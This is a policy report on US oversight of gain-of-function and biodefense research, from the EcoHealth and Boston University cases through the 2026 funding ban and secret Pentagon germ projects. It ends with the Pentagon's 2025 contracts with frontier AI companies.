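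But the condition depended on prompt reporting. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that mice infected with one chimera had become sicker than those infected with the parent virus. NIH called the result unexpected and said EcoHealth had failed to report it right away, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also found that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored the organizations it passed money to, and ended that part of the grant. Critics still argue that the panel should have reviewed the experiments. That question is separate from the origin of COVID-19, which remains disputed.

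### Boston University's chimeric coronavirus

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted results on a chimera they had made by giving an early strain of the COVID-19 virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant, which the virus uses to enter cells. The chimera killed 80% of the infected mice. In the same kind of mice, the early strain killed every animal and Omicron caused only mild illness.

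The university said this was not gain-of-function research because the chimera was less dangerous than the early strain. Critics replied that it was much deadlier than Omicron. Each side compared the chimera with a different parent virus, and the framework did not specify which to use when an experiment combines two.

The university said it had no duty to tell NIH about the experiments, because it had paid for them itself and NIH grants had only helped to develop the tools. Its own biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. NIH officials said the grant documents had not described these experiments, and they began examining whether the framework should have applied, though the results were already public. The department panel could not have reviewed the experiments in advance, because it had seen only three proposals by September 2022, all on influenza.

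Another federal program, the Federal Select Agent Program, came close to covering the chimera. It regulates anyone in the United States who holds certain dangerous pathogens, including private laboratories. In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told the program about planned work that could enhance SARS-CoV-2. That November, the CDC added to the program's list viruses made by inserting genetic material from the original SARS virus into SARS-CoV-2. The Boston chimera combined two strains of SARS-CoV-2, so GAO concluded that it fell outside the program. Because the list named particular combinations, a laboratory could make a different one without registering it.

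### What the 2023 reviews found

In its January 2023 audit, GAO mainly criticized the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which the framework gave no standard for interpreting. One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. Health department and CDC officials agreed that the wording was subjective. NIH officials called it clear and adequate, although NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

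A clearer standard would help agencies treat similar proposals alike, but predicting an experiment's outcome would still be difficult. A provision in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* now partly addresses this difficulty by directing agencies to identify and review federally funded work that unexpectedly creates an enhanced pathogen, even if the policy did not originally cover that work. Developers of frontier models also have difficulty predicting the outcome of a training run when they start it.

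The panel also relied on the funding agencies to refer cases to it. GAO did not accuse NIH of lacking independence, and described a two-stage process in which a program officer flagged proposals and a NIAID committee then checked them. Even so, an agency that had already decided a project was worth funding also decided whether it needed a tougher review. A defense ministry would have the same conflict of interest if it screened AI work it had commissioned.

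Outsiders had little way to check the results because the health department did not disclose who sat on the panel, what qualifications they had or how they applied the eight criteria. Even GAO could not tell whether the panel had the right expertise. Officials said they withheld this information because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, reviewers needed to speak frankly, and proposals contained researchers' unpublished ideas.

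Inglesby and Lipsitch had already argued that these reasons were not enough. NIH publishes the membership of its ordinary grant committees, but the public learned only from a news report in January 2019 that the department had approved new experiments with enhanced pathogens. A bad decision about an ordinary grant mainly risks leaving a better project without money, while a bad decision about these experiments could endanger people who had no part in the research. Inglesby and Lipsitch therefore wanted the department to publish its assessment of risks and benefits, including any dissenting views, before it released funds. GAO made the more modest suggestion that the department describe the panel's expertise and methods without disclosing sensitive details. The department had not done so by December 2025.

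Most privately funded work was not subject to these rules. The framework covered only proposals for health department money, because White House officials had assumed that the federal government paid for most research of this kind. When GAO asked how much was privately funded, they could not say. The older DURC policies were somewhat broader, applying to all work with the listed agents and toxins at institutions that received federal money for the life sciences. Only the select agent program covered laboratories with no federal funding, and only for the pathogens on its list.

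The NSABB completed its own review, *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science*, in March 2023. It thought the definition was too narrow and that even a moderately transmissible or moderately virulent pathogen could pose a severe threat, so the panel should review work that might create one. It also proposed ending the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work, having researchers and their institutions do more of the initial screening, and having the government look for ways to oversee work it did not fund.

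### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that would have combined the separate oversight systems for DURC and enhanced pathogens. Researchers would have checked their own proposals first. An institutional committee would then have helped assess the risks and plan safeguards, and the funding agency would have reviewed the result (Batalis 2024, *Anticipating Biological Risk*). The most dangerous projects would still have gone to a department-level review.

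The new definition no longer required a pathogen to be "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. It also covered an enhanced pathogen regardless of which agent the researchers had started with. Under that wording, NIH could not have excluded the EcoHealth grant merely because the original bat viruses had never infected a person, but it would still have had to predict what the chimeras could do.

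The policy would have left other weaknesses in place. Funding agencies would still have decided which projects needed the department's review, which Britschgi reports that critics complained about. The policy also applied only to federally funded research. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, Executive Order 14292 directed the White House science office to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

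### What broad rules can stop

Virologists object that broad rules stop useful work that carries little risk, and the 2014 pause gave them a good example. Matthew Frieman at the University of Maryland was one of several scientists experimenting with MERS in mice. Researchers use infected animals to study a disease and test treatments before trying them on people. But the pause covered work that might make the virus more harmful to any mammal, so it could apply to adapting the virus to mice even if the result posed no greater danger to people.

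Frieman received permission to continue after two months. Thomas Inglesby, who later joined Lipsitch in calling for stricter oversight, thought it "reasonable and prudent" to end the moratorium for all coronavirus research because no one was trying to make SARS or MERS more contagious in humans (KRCU Public Radio, 2014). The exemptions limited the damage to these projects. Ending the pause for all coronaviruses would have limited it further, but would also have removed the rule that led NIH staff to question EcoHealth's chimeras in 2016.

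How much is lost under a broad rule depends on what the research achieves, and the evidence on that is thin. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said that risky gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. The literature GAO reviewed was divided on how far the research had contributed to vaccines and treatments. Only 11 journal sources met GAO's criteria, and seven of them were commentaries.

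The select agent program provides the clearest example of a broad rule hindering a pandemic response. The CDC did not add SARS-CoV-2 itself to the list during the pandemic. Listing it would have required laboratories to report every positive patient sample, and only registered laboratories with vetted staff could have worked on treatments that required manipulating the virus. The law allowed the CDC to waive such requirements in an emergency for up to 60 days. GAO recommended that the CDC assess the risks of that limit and, if necessary, ask Congress to change it.

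## The 2026 US ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), on May 5, 2025. In it, he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous experiments in the United States with too little oversight, and of funding research in China and other countries where it could not count on anyone to enforce safety rules. He ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in such countries, and to suspend it in the United States at least until the White House science office replaced the 2024 policy. He gave the office 120 days to do so.

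That deadline passed on September 2, 2025. The office did not approve a policy until July 20, 2026, and the government published it on July 28. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who advised NIH on early drafts, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. He said the arguments at NIH were about how much the public would see and whether parts of the government could "bypass the whole process on national security grounds".

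NIH applied the order's definition to research it was already funding. In June 2025 it gave researchers until the end of the month to report any work that met the definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. In July it suspended 40 projects. Britschgi reports that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list because it included low-risk work on bacteria and fungi and almost nothing on viruses. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, says about half the projects concerned tuberculosis.

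Richard Ebright, a Rutgers molecular biologist who has long opposed this research, accused NIH's virology staff of ignoring the order by not reporting their own projects. The short deadline and a loosely worded definition may also have contributed to the gaps in the list, which left out the experiments that critics worried about most. The final policy keeps most of the definition's wording.

### What the ban covers

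The policy bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes fall into five types.

| Type | Listed outcomes |
|---|---|
| Harm | Making a biological agent's effects worse, including by creating mirror organisms |
| Defenses | Weakening immunity or a vaccine against the agent; making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect |
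| Spread | Making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse; changing which species or tissues it infects |
| Hosts | Making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it |
| Revival | Creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent |

Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. Most of the other outcomes resemble the experiments that Gerald Fink's committee singled out in 2004.

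The bigger change is in which agents the policy covers. The 2012 policy applied to 15 agents and toxins, and the 2017 framework to potential pandemic pathogens. The new policy covers any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing or spoil food or equipment. The condition about consequences for society therefore has to separate dangerous experiments from much routine microbiology. The United States Government gives examples of such consequences, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but no threshold.

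Agencies may still fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the outcomes, after a federal review confirms that it is not the prohibited kind. Under the policy, research has this potential if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. This is clearer than "reasonably anticipated", the phrase that GAO criticized in the 2017 framework. But the policy does not define "substantial risk", and the difference between a non-trivial chance and a substantial one can decide whether an experiment goes to review or cannot be funded at all.

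A footnote gives reviewers more discretion. If research would help develop vaccines or treatments, they should weigh that benefit against the possible harm to society, so two experiments with the same risk could get different decisions. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

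Under a separate ban, agencies may not fund any life-sciences research in a country of concern, or by an institution or individual of concern outside the United States.

### One project, from proposal to laboratory

Suppose a university researcher wants NIH money to find out which mutations make tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a new drug. A common method is to grow the bacteria with the drug and study the survivors, so a successful experiment produces resistant bacteria.

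Before applying, the researcher must determine whether the work is or may be dangerous gain-of-function research, and attest to the answer in writing. Drug resistance is on the list, but tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors have other drugs for it, so the researcher may conclude that the experiment could not seriously harm society. In that case they submit a negative attestation, and a university official certifies that the application is accurate. Another researcher could conclude the opposite about the same experiment.

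If the researcher thinks the policy may apply, they consult the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. The government encourages universities to include members of the local community on it. The researcher and the committee write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits before the proposal goes to NIH.

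NIH checks the researcher's answer and can flag a project that the university missed. If it is considering funding the project, it asks the researcher and the committee for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. In this case they might switch to a weakened strain of the bacteria, restrict access to the laboratory and protect the data. The plan has to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, so a safer laboratory alone would not be enough. The 2017 framework, by contrast, let the government approve an experiment that made a pathogen more dangerous if the benefits justified the risks.

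Both documents then go to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for all federal agencies. The panel should give NIH a recommendation within 90 days if practicable. Its members must include experts in fields such as microbiology, ethics and law enforcement. Defense and intelligence agencies must also have a chance to contribute information.

The panel's independence is limited because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. NIH makes the final decision, and the policy does not expressly prevent it from funding a project the panel advised against, unless the work meets the definition of prohibited research. The new panel should at least be more open than its predecessor, whose members the health department kept secret. It must provide its members' names and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, though it can withhold information that would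 compromise national security or reveal business secrets.

If NIH funds the tuberculosis project, the university's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, for example because the resistant bacteria turn out to spread more easily between animals, the researcher must stop immediately and notify NIH, the committee and the university's designated official within 24 hours. A fixed deadline would make disputes like the one between NIH and EcoHealth Alliance easier to settle, but the researcher still has to recognize the danger.

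The rules on publication are much weaker. Researchers describe their precautions to a journal if it asks, and editors "could consider" a stricter review. A risk plan can require researchers to alert publishers before submitting a manuscript, which might avoid the rush of 2011, but journals remain free to publish.

### Audits and penalties

Most proposals will never reach the panel, because most researchers will attest that their work is outside the policy. To check these attestations, the panel may audit up to 25% of them each year, chosen at random. Audits would let the panel find cases itself, which the earlier panel could not do. But the policy sets no minimum, so the panel could audit almost none. A large audit would also require many staff, because researchers across the life sciences have to submit attestations.

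The government can cut off current funding to researchers and institutions that break the rules, and bar them from federal life-sciences money for up to five years. It can also treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own. Grant terms will make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. "Material" is a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money with false statements.

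Researchers may face a penalty for failing to recognize and report unexpected dangerous gain-of-function research, even if they did not lie. Given the choice between a few months' delay and a possible five-year ban, many will probably report doubtful cases or avoid them altogether. That could make dangerous work less likely to go unnoticed, but it could also fill the panel's schedule with harmless projects. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon that she thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research connected with infectious diseases.

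### Research "critical to national security"

Federal agencies can request a faster review for work that responds directly to a declared health or agricultural emergency, or that is "critical to national security". They must first consult the White House science director and the president's national security adviser. The panel then has 30 days to review the work, or less if the matter is urgent.

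As written, this is narrower than the bypass that Nickels said officials had argued about. The panel still reviews the project, and the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research has no national security exception. The policy also applies to military agencies, since it covers every federal agency that funds or conducts life-sciences research.

The faster path could still weaken the review. An agency may request it only if the potential benefits of the research exceed the potential risks, so the panel receives the case after senior officials have answered one of the panel's main questions. The policy doesn't define "critical to national security" or give examples. The panel can also leave sensitive cases out of its public report, so outsiders may never learn how often agencies use this path or what they use it for.

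The emergency provision already covers outbreaks, when there is a good case for speed because a 90-day delay could lead to deaths. The separate national security provision lets an agency hurry the panel when there is no public emergency, and in those cases outsiders are least able to judge whether the hurry was necessary.

### The exclusion of computer-based research

Because the policy exempts most purely computational work, the federal government can still fund researchers to design a new pathogen on a computer. A digital design cannot infect anyone by itself, and a rule that covered all modeling would also hinder work on vaccines. The Trump administration also wants more computational research. Biotechnology is a priority of its Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, according to Nextgov. But the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could give malicious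 actors new ways to make harmful pathogens.

The exclusion also fits awkwardly with the rest of the policy, which counts an information hazard as a possible harm to society. A design for a virus that escapes existing vaccines could be such a hazard before anyone builds the virus. A federally funded team could apparently produce and publish that design without the panel's approval, and a company with no federal funding could then build the virus, also without the panel's approval. The Federal Select Agent Program would apply only if the virus was on its list.

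For now, the White House science office is supposed to convene officials from several agencies to monitor AI in biology. The policy gives this group no deadline and no power to stop a project.

DNA suppliers may be able to stop some dangerous designs at the next step. In November 2026, NIH announced that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for the school's researchers. The requirement begins on July 13, 2027. It also depends on federal funding, so it does not cover a private company buying with its own money.

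### Privately funded research

How the policy applies to privately funded research depends on who conducts it. A university with federal life-sciences funding must check all its life-sciences research against the policy's definitions, whoever pays for it. Each year it must report to its main federal funder any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that is privately funded. The funding ban does not apply to this research, but the government strongly encourages the university to prevent and stop dangerous gain-of-function research.

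Under the 2026 policy, Boston University would have to assess its self-funded experiments with a chimeric coronavirus and include them in its yearly report if they met either definition. It would not need the federal panel's approval before running them.

An institution with no federal funding has even fewer obligations. The government encourages it to adopt similar oversight and warns that not doing so may affect its chances of future federal funding. That gives a company that does not want a grant little reason to comply, and frontier AI companies are in much the same position.

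The government acknowledges the gap in the policy's first footnote, which states that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such research in the United States. Executive Order 14292 had set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding, along with a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's powers. That deadline fell on November 1, 2025. Nearly nine months later, the policy still said that a working group "will" explore new laws and regulations.

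The order also called for publishing information about dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work where the law allowed. The policy treats universities' reports on privately funded work as confidential business information where appropriate, and agencies pass the information on to White House officials. The public may therefore learn less about privately funded projects, which the government has no power to stop, than about those the government funds.

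Congress is considering the Risky Research Review Act, which would create a separate board in the executive branch to review proposals for high-risk research, according to the Congressional Research Service. This could reduce the funding agencies' conflict of interest, but the board would still review only research seeking federal money.

### The argument over a ban

The government's main argument is that some experiments are too dangerous to do. When Trump signed the order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that this research does not protect people from pandemics and could cause one through an accidental leak. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he called the new policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. In its explanation of the policy, the government adds that a single standard will replace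 several "complex and subjective" ones, and that it does not intend to obstruct ordinary research or the development of vaccines and treatments.

Ebright had feared a much weaker policy. In September 2025 he told Britschgi that the administration might restrict research only in China and other countries of concern, although the same experiments would be just as dangerous in the United States. The final ban applies in the United States as well as in those countries.

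The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are broad enough to hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That spending would reduce the danger of accidents but do little about the misuse of published results.

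Other critics doubt that the government needs another panel. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap it would fill and who would choose its members. GAO's audits partly answer her first question, since they showed how much the earlier panel depended on funding agencies to send it cases. Her second question is harder to answer because the policy lists the expertise members need but does not explain how agencies should choose them.

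The suspended tuberculosis projects support the microbiologists' complaint that a broad definition stops useful work. Supporters of a ban also have reason to worry, since the same process apparently missed many of the virus experiments it was supposed to find. Clear guidance for researchers might help with both problems by specifying how serious and how likely the consequences must be for an experiment to fall under the definition.

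### Whether the new system exists yet

Federal agencies had until October 18, 2026, to set up the review panel. The policy gives two different deadlines for their guidance, 180 days in one place and 120 in another. NIH chose the shorter one, which fell on November 17.

By early December, there seemed to be no public announcement of the panel or NIH's guidance. In its list, which had entries as recent as November 16, Harvard Medical School still advised researchers to watch for guidance and described the flagged projects as paused. The guidance was due the next day, so the list cannot show whether NIH missed the deadline. If the panel did not exist by November 16, it was already four weeks late, but the agencies could have created it without announcing it.

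Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up their own committees, but the policy is inconsistent about which of them need one. One passage requires a committee only where researchers propose or carry out work that could become dangerous gain-of-function research. Another requires one at every institution with federal life-sciences funding. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the requirement in the second, broader way.

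The delay matters most to researchers whose work NIH has already paused. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until agencies issued their guidance and set up the review system. Some of the tuberculosis researchers have been waiting since July 2025 to learn whether their experiments are dangerous enough to ban.

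## Biodefense research: when the military is the sponsor

The 2026 policy on gain-of-function research applies to military agencies, although they can ask for a faster review of work "critical to national security". The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, also binds these agencies. It bans biological weapons but lets governments prepare defenses against them. The convention has 187 member states, according to UNODA's *About the Biological Weapons Convention*.

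### What the convention allows

The first paragraph of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from making, acquiring or keeping germs and toxins unless the kind and amount can be justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An army may therefore grow a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine. The second paragraph forbids weapons and delivery equipment "designed" to use germs or toxins in war or for other hostile ends, with no exception for protective purposes.

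The convention does not say how much of an agent is too much, and Article I does not mention research, as Enemark points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*. Whether a project is legal under the article's first paragraph depends largely on its purpose, which outsiders have trouble judging. Scientists need to know how a germ infects people, resists drugs and spreads through the air whether they want to defend against it or use it as a weapon. In 2004 the deputy director of a new US biodefense center summed up its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark observes that the same words would describe a weapons program. The National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) still describes defensive research as difficult to distinguish from offensive research.

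Governments have underestimated some rivals' biological weapons programs and doubted that others had ended. The Soviet Union hid a huge program behind what looked like a pharmaceutical organization. The defector Ken Alibek later recalled that Soviet scientists "didn't believe a word" of President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons, even though Nixon had ordered the American stockpile destroyed.

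Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to send each other yearly declarations about their biodefense work, but these are not legally binding and have generally been poor, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, site visits and investigations. The United States rejected it on July 25, 2001. It argued that full declarations would expose weaknesses in its defenses, while exemptions would let a cheating state hide weapons work. It also doubted that inspectors would find secret facilities, which can be small and temporary. In 2009 the Obama administration declined to revive the negotiations, according to Tucker's *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*.

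### Three secret projects

Six weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, the public learned that the country had been running secret biodefense projects. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in the New York Times on September 4, 2001, described three of them.

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997 to find out how well a small Soviet-designed bomb would spread germs. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy such bombs. When its spies could not obtain one, the agency built a model and tested it at Battelle, a military contractor, using harmless substitutes for the germs. CIA lawyers concluded that the Biological Weapons Convention allowed this because the intent was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after it was under way. One of its lawyers then led a review by several departments, which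 also found no violation. After the tests ended in 2000, officials argued about the project again without reaching agreement. A State Department official maintained that the treaty banned even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it.

In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available equipment. The agency wanted to know whether terrorists could do the same, and whether a pattern in their purchases could reveal them. The factory worked, and the purchases formed no revealing pattern. It produced only harmless substitutes for biological weapons agents. Zanders and colleagues attribute the legal review of the project to the CIA, although the Pentagon ran the project. Former Clinton administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported the factory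 to the White House.

Project Jefferson, a program of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, included a controversial plan to re-create an altered strain of anthrax. Russian scientists had reported in 1997 that the strain could overcome Russia's vaccine in hamsters, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether it could also overcome the different vaccine that American soldiers received. Russia had repeatedly promised a sample but never sent one. The CIA drew up plans to make the strain, then hesitated because it had no specific report of anyone trying to turn it into a weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency took over in 2001, and Pentagon lawyers approved the proposal.

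Enemark writes that Project Jefferson had already produced the strain. But on the day of the disclosure, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that nobody in the United States had made it (U.S. Department of Defense, *News Briefing*, 2001). The Pentagon approved the work that October.

The former officials said nobody briefed President Clinton on any of these programs. One conceded that someone should have been responsible for checking that the projects both improved American defenses and complied with the country's treaty commitments.

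Accounts differ on what Congress knew. The CIA said it had briefed the appropriate congressional committees on its work. Tucker writes in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies had exceeded the limits the White House set on defensive research in 1975, and that Congress was not informed of the change. Both accounts could be true if the agencies described a project to a committee without mentioning that it departed from earlier policy.

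### Were the projects legal?

The Bush administration said that all three projects complied with the treaty because they were defensive. Clarke argued that the government had to protect soldiers from surprises such as a strain that their vaccine could not stop. She said the anthrax plan had gone through legal reviews, consultations between agencies and briefings to Congress, and that secrecy kept enemies from learning about American defenses. But when reporters asked, she said she did not think the details revealed so far had damaged the program. Her answer is a reason to doubt that the government needed to hide the existence of the projects, though it may have had good reason to hide the results.

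The critics' legal case is strongest against Clear Vision, because the treaty's paragraph on weapons has no exception for protective purposes. Enemark compares the bomb to a rifle, which is still designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir paint. Tucker summarizes the argument of other critics, who think the drafters made this ban unconditional so that no state could collect all the parts of a weapon and call the work defensive research.

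The CIA answered that its model lacked a fuse and other parts, so it could not have worked as a weapon. Officials may also have relied on American criminal law, which, unlike the treaty, exempts delivery systems meant for peaceful purposes. James Leonard, who had led the American team that negotiated the treaty, called the research "foolish, but not illegal" when Miller and colleagues described it to him. Yet Enemark also cites Leonard as saying the treaty was never meant to permit delivery devices for defense.

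Jefferson is easier to defend, because the Pentagon planned to make only a small amount of a strain that Russian scientists had already described. Bacchus falls between the two, because it produced nothing harmful but the same equipment could have produced real anthrax.

The government's view of defensive research had also shifted. In 1989 the commander of the Army's main biodefense institute told a Senate committee that the treaty prohibited research to make microbes more virulent or easier to spread. By 2001, Pentagon lawyers had approved a plan to make a strain of anthrax that might resist a vaccine.

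Even if the projects were legal, keeping them secret did harm. The United States usually sent more detailed yearly declarations than other countries, but it had left out Clear Vision and Bacchus. The anthrax work did not yet have approval, so it was not due for declaration. An editorial in the CBW Conventions Bulletin, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), argued that a government reassures other states when it routinely declares where it does biodefense work and what kind, but that the same information becomes damaging when it leaks.

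Few governments complained publicly, perhaps because the attacks of September 11 came a week later. A European official told Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, that the projects would make it easier for other countries to pass off questionable work as biodefense. When the United States accused Iran that November of having a biological weapons program, Iran cited the secret American projects in its reply.

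### The live anthrax shipments

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and supplied them to government and commercial laboratories that were developing defenses against the disease. On May 22, 2015, a private company told the CDC that its sample contained live spores. Between 2004 and 2015, Dugway sent live anthrax in 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors, according to GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018). The recipients were in all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

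Dugway had tested each of its 86 batches and issued a "death certificate" for every one. When staff used a new CDC method to retest the 33 batches they still had, they found live spores in 17. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found no single cause. Scientists did not know enough about how radiation affects different strains and concentrations of anthrax, or about whether damaged spores could repair themselves. Also, the only way to be certain that a batch contained no live spores was to use up the whole batch in testing.

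The Pentagon's first review, in July 2015, concluded that staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly but that the protocols were flawed, Inside Defense reported. The Army's investigation, published that December, found evidence that some employees had manipulated or carelessly prepared the documents behind the death certificates. Managers had failed to investigate earlier accidents, and had blamed outsiders or played down the accidents in reports to headquarters. The investigators named 12 people whom the Army should consider holding accountable, but could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments. They concluded that the shipments had posed no risk to public health.

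Inspectors had missed these problems for years. They came only every two or three years. Laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and tended to cut back their work with dangerous agents. The inspectors checked written procedures and the building's condition, but not the production protocols. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that inspectors had visited some military laboratories irregularly or not at all, and that managers had left significant deficiencies uncorrected.

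The CDC, a civilian agency, had power over the Dugway laboratory because the laboratory needed CDC registration to hold anthrax. In August 2015 the Army's investigators found contamination outside the sealed area where staff were supposed to handle the bacteria. They told the CDC, which inspected the laboratory again and suspended its registration, first for anthrax and three days later for every agent on the federal list.

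The Pentagon stopped shipping inactivated anthrax, put the Secretary of the Army in charge of safety across its high-risk laboratories, and created an office in March 2016 to help oversee them. By March 2018, the Pentagon reported carrying out 18 of the Army's 35 recommendations and working on the rest, but GAO found that it had no way to measure whether the changes worked. The Army had also ordered Dugway's biological testing mission moved to a research center in Maryland without rules to manage conflicts of interest between testing and research.

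Outside experts disagreed about the response. Amesh Adalja, a physician who studies biological threats, told National Geographic (2016) that the Pentagon's report was hard-hitting and appropriately thorough. Richard Ebright called its commitments inadequate and wanted a criminal investigation.

### Who can check classified research

The rules on dual-use research covered only some military biology. The 2012 DURC policy would have applied to defense laboratories, but only to work with the agents and toxins on its list, so it would not have covered a project like Clear Vision or Bacchus, which used harmless substitutes. The 2017 framework applied to research funded by the health department, so it left out research that the Pentagon funded.

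Classified research had even less outside review. When the government created the NSABB, it excluded government-sponsored research that was classified from the start, on the grounds that such work had other oversight. Tucker found in 2004 that this oversight was extremely limited. Each agency judged whether its own biodefense work complied with the treaty. The Pentagon did this through a Compliance Review Group, which did not answer to the National Security Council or to the State Department, the lead agency for interpreting arms control treaties. Tucker warned that an agency's lawyers could face pressure to find loopholes for projects in which the agency had a stake.

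Tucker proposed a board with members from several departments to review all such work, including projects whose existence is secret. Agencies would send detailed reports to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members and staff can read classified material, and the law would protect scientists who exposed illegal work. The yearly treaty declarations would list classified projects without sensitive technical details. These changes would have made it harder for the Pentagon to build a germ factory without the White House knowing, but they would not have settled what the treaty permits, since a review by several departments had approved Clear Vision. Tucker cautioned that agencies can collude, especially in extreme secrecy.

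Military sponsors can also seek advice before research begins. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has advisory groups on the legal, ethical and dual-use aspects of its programs. Evans reports in Issues in Science and Technology that these groups have influenced calls for proposals and the research. But because the program managers form the groups, the groups work better as advisers than as an independent check.

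Parts of the same government can restrain each other if they have different responsibilities and enough power. The CDC could stop Dugway's work with anthrax. The CIA's Clear Vision project became controversial after White House officials and congressional committees heard about it, and the agency did not ask for more money to continue. The State Department official who objected to the project had no power to stop it, and the tests were already over.

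All of these checks depended on someone finding out. The public learned about Clear Vision and Bacchus from journalists, and the Army learned about the live anthrax from a company that tested a sample in its own laboratory. The maker of an AI model may have no comparable way to find a fault in a copy running on a classified network.

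## The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon chose the equipment and set the rules for the small germ factory it built in Nevada, but it buys frontier AI from companies that have their own rules and far more civilian customers than military ones. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

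For more than a year the public knew little about the contracts' terms. The Pentagon had used "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the usual federal purchasing rules. Jack Poulson, who writes about military technology contracts, explains that the government therefore doesn't have to list them on USASpending.gov, its public record of spending. The Intercept sued for the records with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In September 2026 it reported on more than 400 pages it had obtained, many of them heavily redacted.

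### What the companies agreed to do

All four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses include logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decisions. In its announcement, CDAO stressed "agentic" systems, which carry out a series of steps on their own.

The contracts also set up a regular exchange of information. The Pentagon may give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats. One stated purpose of the briefings is to inform the "development / release of technologies", so military needs could influence what a company builds or releases for everyone else. In return, the companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and what they expect future models to do.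 Google also agreed to report on how America's adversaries use AI.

Engineers and policy experts from all four companies join the Pentagon in person for tabletop exercises, which simulate crises. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, also places company engineers inside the military to help staff install and use the system. They may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations. Engineers there could notice misuse that nobody at OpenAI's offices would see, but their main job is to make the system useful to the military.

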